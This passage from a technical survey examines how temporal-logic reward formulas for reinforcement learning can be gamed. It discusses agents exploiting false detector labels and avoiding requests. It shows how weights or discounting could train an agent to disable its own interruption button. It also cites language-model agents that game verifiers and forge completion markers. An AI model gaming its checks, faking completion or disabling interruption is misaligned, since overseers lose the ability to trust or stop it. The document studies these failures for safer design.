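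In their experiments this mistake lowers the agent's reward, because the reward during training comes from the true labels. They prove that in this setting the choice of detector does not change the optimal behaviour, so an agent that learns well enough discovers that the pyrite cell is worthless. If the reward came from the detector instead, digging at the pyrite cell would earn as much as digging for gold, and it would be the better choice if the cell were closer.

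A method that tolerates random noise may still be vulnerable to an agent that exploits errors. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac and Nodari (2026) learn a reward machine from noisy label histories, and their agents perform about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. But an error rate measured on ordinary data is a poor guide to how often an agent will meet errors if it looks for them. If a detector is wrong at one cell in a hundred, an agent that wanders at random meets the error on 1% of its visits, while an agent rewarded for the false label can learn to go there every time (own arithmetic).

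Changing the connectives cannot fix false labels. A designer might add "the sensor is uncovered" as a proposition, but that proposition would also need a detector. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking that exploits a flawed reward from reward hacking that exploits a loosely constrained environment, and notes that they need different repairs, although the boundary is fuzzy. False labels mostly require changes outside the reward formula, such as better sensors or checks that the agent cannot reach. In the toaster experiment by Li, Vasile and Belta, cameras behind the robot tracked the position of its gripper, so the robot could not easily have changed the measurement without moving its arm.

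### Evidence from trained agents

There seems to be no published case of a trained agent exploiting a reward computed from discounted LTL, geometric LTL or LTL[F]. The argument above rests on the semantics of these logics and on analogy with agents that exploit other rewards. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the logics are safe, since most of the work on them proves theorems and few agents seem to have trained on such rewards in environments rich enough for exploitation.

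The closest evidence comes from Bacchiani, who used rewards that were Boolean or Boolean with a bonus for progress. On Taxi, agents avoided the trigger even under a reward that ignored the formula, so the formula's reward cannot be the cause. On an office delivery grid, agents satisfied a clause about avoiding decorations because a free route went around them. The choice of reward affected how often agents left a clause unused only on FrozenLake.

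It is hard to show that a reward caused such behaviour, even by weakening the clause, retraining and comparing the two agents. Bacchiani proves that if some policy satisfies the original formula with certainty, that policy is also optimal for the weakened one, so a difference between the agents may only reflect how each learner broke a tie. He also checked 4,526 subformula occurrences in 173 published task specifications, and only 631 passed his syntactic screen for a usable experiment. A graded reward does not necessarily help. On FrozenLake under geometric LTL, the path that avoids act is the better of the two both with and without the reset clause (own derivation).

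Language models show behavior analogous to token compliance and false labels. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models exploit implicit assumptions in how a verifier defines correctness, so their outputs pass the check without the intended reasoning. The paper draws on inductive logic programming, where a program must cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A program that only lists the positive examples meets this requirement without containing any general rule.

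*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests language-model agents that use software tools. Its categories include forging "completion" markers for work the agent has not done, and producing files that pass a shallow format check but omit the content. A completion marker is a label in the sense used here. Neither paper tests temporal logic, and neither covers avoided triggers or useless margins.

### The case for grading

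Many researchers have hoped that temporal logic would prevent specification gaming. Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, use it for that reason, as Li, Vasile and Belta did before them. Their argument applies to Boolean formulas, and there is some evidence for it. One of Bacchiani's tests uses DeepMind's Safe Interruptibility grid, where an agent can press a button that prevents it from being interrupted. Under the ordinary task reward, 47 of 50 trained agents pressed the button. With either reward based on a formula that forbids pressing it, none of the 50 did, although this meant they reached the goal in only half of their runs.

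Grading lets a designer rank behaviours that all satisfy the formula. Without it, chance during training determines which of those behaviours an agent learns. In another of Bacchiani's office tasks, agents had to collect coffee and mail, in either order, and deliver them. Every trained agent succeeded with the same return, and roughly half collected the coffee first. A designer who wants the coffee hot can write an LTL[F] formula that gives full value to collecting the mail first and 0.9 to the other order. Agents also learn the distinctions a formula makes. When Bacchiani trained 50 agents with a formula that required visiting the act square and another 50 with a formula that forbade it, every run converged to the objective it was given.

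A designer can also find flaws in a graded formula before training. Almagor and colleagues show how to compute the best trace for an LTL[F] formula. To check for gaming, the designer can add the unwanted behaviour as a conjunct and recompute the best score. For the formula with the cap, adding "no user ever sends a request" gives a best score of 1, and the trace that achieves it contains the token request (own derivation). For discounted LTL, their algorithm can decide whether any trace exceeds a given threshold, which is enough to find that an idle server can beat 0.9.

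A hand-written reward is harder to examine this way. Li, Vasile and Belta searched over the coefficients of their comparison rewards. They explain that in the toaster task, a large coefficient on reaching the slot leads the learner to neglect the other parts. Reading the reward function doesn't reveal this interaction, because it depends on how large each distance gets during training.

Finally, a flaw in a graded formula at least has consistent effects. If avoiding requests scores strictly higher than serving them, a well-trained agent will avoid them in every training run, and testing is likely to reveal it. If a Boolean formula scores the two behaviors equally, one run may produce an agent that serves requests well and the next an idle one.

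### The case against

Each repair above added something for the agent to optimise. The request formula had no numbers until the designer added a discount factor to get prompt grants, which made avoiding requests strictly better than serving them. The cap on empty runs removed that incentive but introduced the token request. Counting only users' requests made a new label worth faking, and requiring those requests to keep coming added another discount factor. The designer could find each of these flaws in the formula, but only after thinking of the behaviour. The search for a best trace has the same limitation, because somebody has to describe the unwanted behaviour as a conjunct, and no proposition represents the lamp from the previous section.

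Weights and discount factors are as easy to misjudge as rewards. In the earlier interruption-button example, the Boolean formula F goal ∧ G ¬button can be satisfied in at most half of the runs, because the agent is interrupted in the rest. If the designer replaces "and" with a weighted average that gives the ban on the button a weight w, an agent that presses the button always reaches the goal and scores 1 − w. An agent that leaves it alone scores 1 when it reaches the goal and w when it does not, for an average of (1 + w)/2. Pressing is better whenever w is below 1/3, so a designer who gave the ban a weight of 0.3 would train an agent to disable its own interruption mechanism (own arithmetic).

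Strict discounting can have the same effect without any weights. Suppose the goal is six steps away, or eight if the agent goes by way of the button and presses it at step 5. At λ = 0.9, F_λ goal ∧ G_λ ¬button gives 0.41 to a run that presses the button. Leaving the button alone earns 0.53 in runs without an interruption and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.27 (own arithmetic). Under the Boolean formula, or discounted LTL with an ordinary G, leaving the button alone scores higher. A designer who replaced G with G_λ to obtain the learning guarantee would therefore introduce the fault without changing anything that looks like a priority.

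## Grading only among behaviours that satisfy the Boolean formula

A designer who wants to put the Boolean requirement first can leave it undiscounted and use the grade only to choose among behaviours that satisfy it. Almagor and colleagues' logic can express this in a single formula. As noted earlier, G q ∧ F_0.9 p leaves SLOW-SAFE at 0.12 and lowers FAST-UNSAFE to 0.

This is enough if the agent controls the outcome completely, because every run that keeps q and reaches p scores above 0 and every other run scores 0. The best run therefore satisfies the Boolean formula if any run can. In such a system, the algorithm of Nakagawa and Hasuo finds a run within a chosen margin of the best. The margin has to be smaller than the best score. If the quickest run that satisfies the formula takes 60 steps, it scores 0.002, and with a margin of 0.01 the algorithm could return a run that violates q (own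 arithmetic).

### Risk taken for speed

The wrong rankings return when outcomes are random. Suppose a hasty policy reaches p at step 2 but violates q in half of its runs. Its average score under G q ∧ F_0.9 p is 0.5 × 0.81, or 0.41, more than three times the score of a policy that always produces SLOW-SAFE. Arriving k steps sooner raises the average as long as the added risk of a violation is below 1 − λ^k. At λ = 0.9, this limit is 10% for saving one step and 85% for saving 18 steps (own derivation).

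Quality operators have the same problem. In an example from Almagor and Kupferman, a protocol should close its connection to a hard drive as soon as possible, but more data may arrive in the second cycle. Closing in the first cycle scores 1 if no more data arrives and 0 if some does, because that data is lost. Closing in the second cycle scores 1 if data arrives and 1/2 if it does not. Closing in the first cycle therefore has the higher average score whenever the chance of more data is below one third. At 30%, it averages 0.70, compared with 0.65 for closing in the second cycle, but it loses data in 30% of runs (own arithmetic).

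The designer can limit the risk by giving speed less weight in the score. With the necessity operator from LTL[F], a violating run scores 0, and a run that reaches p at step n while q stays true scores 1 − w + w·λ^n, where w is the share of the score that depends on speed. The table compares three policies at λ = 0.9, using my own calculations.

| Policy | G q ∧ F_0.9 p | w = 0.1 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
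| p at step 20, q always | 0.12 | 0.912 | 0.991 |
| p at step 2 in 50% of runs, q fails in the rest | 0.41 | 0.491 | 0.499 |
| p at step 2 in 99% of runs, q fails in the rest | 0.80 | 0.971 | 0.988 |

At w = 0.1 the coin flip loses by a wide margin, but the agent still accepts a 1% risk. It stops accepting that risk once w is below about 0.014. In general, a policy's average can't exceed its satisfaction probability. If P is the best satisfaction probability available, the policy that achieves it averages at least (1 − w)P, so the policy with the highest average satisfies the formula with probability at least (1 − w)P (own derivation).

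If the quality measure is an LTL[F] formula, a small enough w removes the trade, because only finitely many policies need comparing. But how small w must be depends on the gap between the best and second-best satisfaction probabilities, which a learner does not know in advance. A small w also makes ties harder to break. If even the best policies fail in 10% of runs, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.3 from those failures, while at w = 0.01 arriving at step 2 rather than step 20 changes the score by only 0.006. A learner would need about 19,000 runs of each policy for that difference to reach two standard errors (own arithmetic).

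### A minimum value with probability 1

Almagor and Kupferman rule out such gambles directly. The designer chooses a threshold t, and their algorithm finds the system with the highest expected value among those whose value is at least t with probability 1. It works in two stages:

1. Build an automaton that accepts the traces with a value of at least t, and find the states from which the system can still reach such a value with probability 1. Delete every output that could lead out of these states for some input.
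2. Give each remaining state a reward equal to the highest value, from t upwards, that the system can secure there with probability 1. Then maximise the long-run average reward. Every run eventually settles in a region where this reward is constant, so its average is the value it secures.

The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is without a threshold. The designer can also use two formulas, one for the hard requirement and one for the quality to maximise. Using G q as the hard requirement excludes the hasty policy.

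Their example of this loss is a server that sends four messages over a channel that is noisy with probability p in each cycle. A plain message scores 1 if the channel is quiet and 0 if it is noisy. An encoded message always gets through but scores 3/4, and the run's value is the average over the four messages. They show that a threshold lowers the expected value when p is small. Their servers decide in advance which messages to encode, but the expected value falls much less if the server can detect noise after each cycle. It can then send the first two messages plain and, if both get lost, encode the other two. If only one gets lost, it sends the third plain and encodes the fourth only if the third also gets lost. The table gives the values at p = 0.1. The third row is my own calculation and is not part of their example.

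| Server | Guaranteed value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes nothing | 0 | 0.900 |
| Always encodes two of the four | 0.375 | 0.825 |
| Encodes only when the guarantee requires it | 0.375 | 0.899 |
| Encodes everything | 0.750 | 0.750 |

So a modest guarantee can be almost free, while one of 3/4 forces the server to encode every message.

With this method, sometimes no system meets the threshold, and the designer then has to lower it. A worse problem is that the only system that meets it may be one that avoids the task. This happens with the server whose connection lets it grant its one request in 90% of runs, when the formula caps the score of an empty run at 1/4 and the threshold is also 1/4. Staying open is not acceptable, because it scores 0 in 10% of runs. Closing the intake scores exactly 1/4 in every run, so the method accepts it, although staying open averages 0.90 (own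 derivation).

The algorithm also relies on each LTL[F] formula having finitely many possible values, so it does not cover discounted operators. A threshold on a discounted value would often be useless, because if the wait for p is random and has no upper limit, no positive threshold on the value of F_λ p is met with probability 1 (own derivation).

### Satisfaction first, quality second

A lexicographic objective compares two policies by satisfaction probability and considers quality only if they tie. It avoids the conflict between breaking ties and ranking policies because it keeps two numbers for each policy instead of one averaged score. Voloshin and colleagues use this order to choose among optimal policies.

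Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, show that strategies with the same probability of reaching a target can differ greatly in how long they take. Their example is a slippery Frozen Lake grid, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Storm, a standard tool for checking probabilistic systems, returned a strategy that has the highest probability of reaching the target but takes 345 steps on average. Other strategies with the same probability take 34 steps on average.

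Their method first computes the best probability of reaching the target from every state. It then deletes each action for which the average of this probability over the next states is below its value in the current state. Finally, it minimises the expected number of steps using the remaining actions. The method takes two calls to existing tools and runs in polynomial time.

Deleting actions is not enough. An action that leaves the robot where it is does not lower the robot's best probability, so it is not deleted, but a robot that repeats it forever never arrives. The last stage removes such behaviour because it takes infinitely many steps.

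The step count covers only the runs that reach the target, since a robot that falls into a hole never gets there. One way to restrict the count to these runs is to reweight the transitions. Suppose the robot's best probability of reaching the target is 0.8, and an action leads with equal probability to cells where it is 1 and 0.6. Among successful runs, the robot then moves to the first cell with probability 0.5 × 1/0.8, or 62.5%, and to the second with probability 37.5%. The reweighted probabilities add up to 1 for exactly the actions that remain after the deletion (own derivation).

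Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use the same method for a second problem, in which the agent first maximises the probability of staying in a safe set of states and then its average reward along safe runs. A strategy is optimal for safety exactly when it uses only the remaining actions. For reaching a target, they know of no exact finite description of the optimal strategies, because the agent can wait any finite number of steps without harm but cannot wait forever. A lexicographic optimum may therefore not exist. For example, if the requirement is F p and the quality measure is higher the later p occurs, every policy that reaches p can be improved by waiting one more step (own derivation).

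#### The order replaces the weights

Lexicographic objectives can have more than two levels. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) covers lists of goals of the form "reach this set" or "avoid this set", in games where an opponent also makes moves. The same idea works for the grant formula, which corresponds to three nested LTL formulas for the values "at least 1/4", "at least 3/4" and "1". A designer can maximise the probabilities of these formulas in order instead of weighting them.

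The earlier scheduler can give a one-step grant immediately or try to reserve two steps, and if the reservation fails, it gives a one-step grant a step late. If the weakest formula comes first, both options are certain to satisfy "at least 1/4", but only the immediate grant is certain to satisfy "at least 3/4", so the scheduler never tries to reserve, even if reservations succeed 99.9% of the time. If the strongest formula comes first, it always tries, even if reservations succeed once in a thousand attempts (own derivation). The designer doesn't have to choose any numbers, but either order leads to an extreme choice.

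*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives lexicographic objectives from axioms about preferences, with AI safety in mind. By definition, an infinitesimal gain in the first priority outweighs a large gain in the second, and the agent must consider both the probability of safety and the expected reward when making decisions. This ordering is reasonable if the first priority is to avoid injuring anyone, but much less so if it is to reach a charger, because the agent would still accept any delay to avoid a tiny risk, as it would under the Boolean objective.

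Strict priority also does not prevent gaming. Closing the intake still raises the server's probability of satisfying the formula, and no quality measure ranked second can outweigh that gain.

#### Learning with two objectives

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms for learning with several rewards ranked by priority and proves that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. It also uses the algorithms to impose safety constraints on an agent. The convergence guarantee does not bound how long learning takes, and no such bound can exist when the priority order is strict.

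Suppose one route always arrives in 20 steps and another takes 2 steps but fails with probability δ. If δ is 0, the short route ranks higher because the two tie on satisfaction, but the long route ranks higher if δ is even one in a billion. At that failure rate, there is a 37% chance that a billion trials of the short route would include no failures.

A designer can instead require a satisfaction probability within ε of the best and a quality about as good as the strict order would give. The short route then qualifies whenever δ is at most ε. For ε = 0.01, 459 trials without a failure are enough to accept it with 99% confidence (own arithmetic). This tolerance solves the problem when each trial shows whether the requirement was met, but no single trial can establish "always q".

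In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025; journal version 2026), Kazemi, Perez and colleagues put satisfaction first and long-run average reward second for an agent that learns in a single run without resets. They assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes the trap in the two-action example, which the agent cannot leave.

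They also restrict the requirement to absolute liveness properties, which no finite beginning of a run can violate, such as "p infinitely often". In a communicating MDP, these properties hold with probability 0 or 1, so the first priority becomes a yes-or-no question. Combining the MDP with the automaton for the formula can create new dead ends, so they construct the reward machine to prevent this. In their experiments, the method reliably reached optimal policies where earlier methods failed because they lacked resets.

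The restriction excludes G q, which a single step can violate. Kazemi and colleagues point out that putting F in front of any satisfiable formula turns it into an absolute liveness property. But if G q is a safety rule such as avoiding collisions, F G q allows any finite number of collisions before the agent starts to follow the rule permanently.

### Quality in programs that must end

Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018), in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, separate a hard condition from the grade in a setting without probabilities. They interpret the task over finite traces because their programs must eventually stop. In their example, a robot vacuum should clean the living room and the bedroom, but never a room that the cat is in. The designer assumes that the cat eventually leaves each room.

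If the designer writes this as the single formula "if the cat leaves each room, both rooms get clean", the robot can satisfy it by stopping after the first step. The cat has not yet been out of each room, so the assumption is false on that short trace and the formula holds vacuously. Camacho and colleagues therefore evaluate the assumption over the infinite future and the task only over the robot's finite run. A strategy is admissible if it stops whenever the assumption holds.

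An LTL[F] formula then ranks the admissible strategies. It could give 0.7 for a clean bedroom and 0.3 for a clean living room. The hard condition is only that the robot stops, so a strategy that stops without cleaning anything is still admissible but ranks last.

Strategies are ranked by their worst-case value, so if the environment can force a value of 0, they all tie, including those that waste a favourable situation. Camacho and colleagues call a strategy strongly optimal if, after every possible history, it secures the best value that can still be guaranteed. To build one, they set up a game for each possible value, in which the system tries to secure at least that value. The system tracks all the games at once and plays the highest-value one it can still win. This takes doubly exponential time, like the other synthesis problems here.

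If the assumption describes the effects of the robot's actions carelessly, the robot can still make it false by performing two actions with contradictory effects, which leaves the robot with no obligation. The cited remedy is to use only assumptions that the environment can always fulfil, whatever the robot does.

### The price for a learner

The impossibility result for PAC learning applies again when the formula includes an undiscounted requirement. Suppose p holds at step 0. Then F_λ p has value 1, and G q ∧ F_λ p has value 1 if q always holds and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that could learn the mixed formula in every MDP could therefore also learn G q in every MDP, but the two-action example shows that this is impossible (own derivation). Lexicographic objectives have the same problem because their first priority is the Boolean formula itself.

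One remedy is to know a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If the bound is 0.001, trying an action 4,603 times reveals any particular possible outcome with 99% confidence. If it is one in a billion, this takes 4.6 billion tries (own arithmetic). Once the learner knows which transitions are possible, it can work out which policies satisfy the formula with probability 1, because in a finite MDP this does not depend on how likely the transitions are. It needs the actual probabilities only to maximise quality. A bound that is too high is dangerous, because the learner may treat a rare slip into a trap as impossible.

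Learning can be slow even when the bound is correct. Suppose a task has ten stages, the agent passes each with probability 0.1, and a failure sends it back to the start. No transition is rare, but finishing the task takes about 11 billion steps on average (own arithmetic). Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi's polynomial guarantee accounts for this by also counting the time the system takes to settle, so it is weak in such an environment.

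The other remedy is a finite horizon, which requires no knowledge of the environment. The designer requires q only for the first H steps, or requires an answer only to requests that arrive during those steps. Every step within the horizon counts equally, unlike with strict discounting. With H = 1,000, LATE-DROPPED scores 0, as it does with an ordinary G.

The wait for each grant can still be discounted. With λ = 0.9, two traces that agree for the first 1,043 steps differ in value by at most 0.01, so the unrolling argument for strict discounting applies here too (own derivation). Requiring safety for a fixed number of steps also compares favourably with G_0.99, which had a horizon of 459 steps and lowered the value of the action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a slip by only 0.01. Requiring safety for the same 459 steps lowers the action's value by 0.045 (own arithmetic).

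This approach needs a counter, which can multiply the number of states by H. Its requirement also ends abruptly, so an agent that knows the time has no reason to answer a request at step 1,001. The abrupt end matters little for a delivery or a single shift, which end anyway, but it is a serious defect for a server that runs for years.

A third option keeps strict discounting but discounts the requirement much more slowly than the goal. Under G_0.9999 q ∧ F_0.9 p, FAST-UNSAFE scores 0.001 and SLOW-SAFE still scores 0.12. By my calculation, a trace that reaches p at step 5 outranks SLOW-SAFE only if q first fails at about step 1,300 or later. A discount factor so close to 1 makes the horizon much longer, and mixing factors may require infinite memory.

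None of these remedies removes the incentive to gamble, because a learnable score is still an average. For a task with a natural end, a designer can use a finite horizon with the tolerant version of the lexicographic order and estimate satisfaction and quality separately. The ranking is then faithful up to ε, and the number of samples needed has a bound that does not depend on the transition probabilities (own derivation). For a task without an end, the designer has to know something about the environment or accept that late violations count for less.
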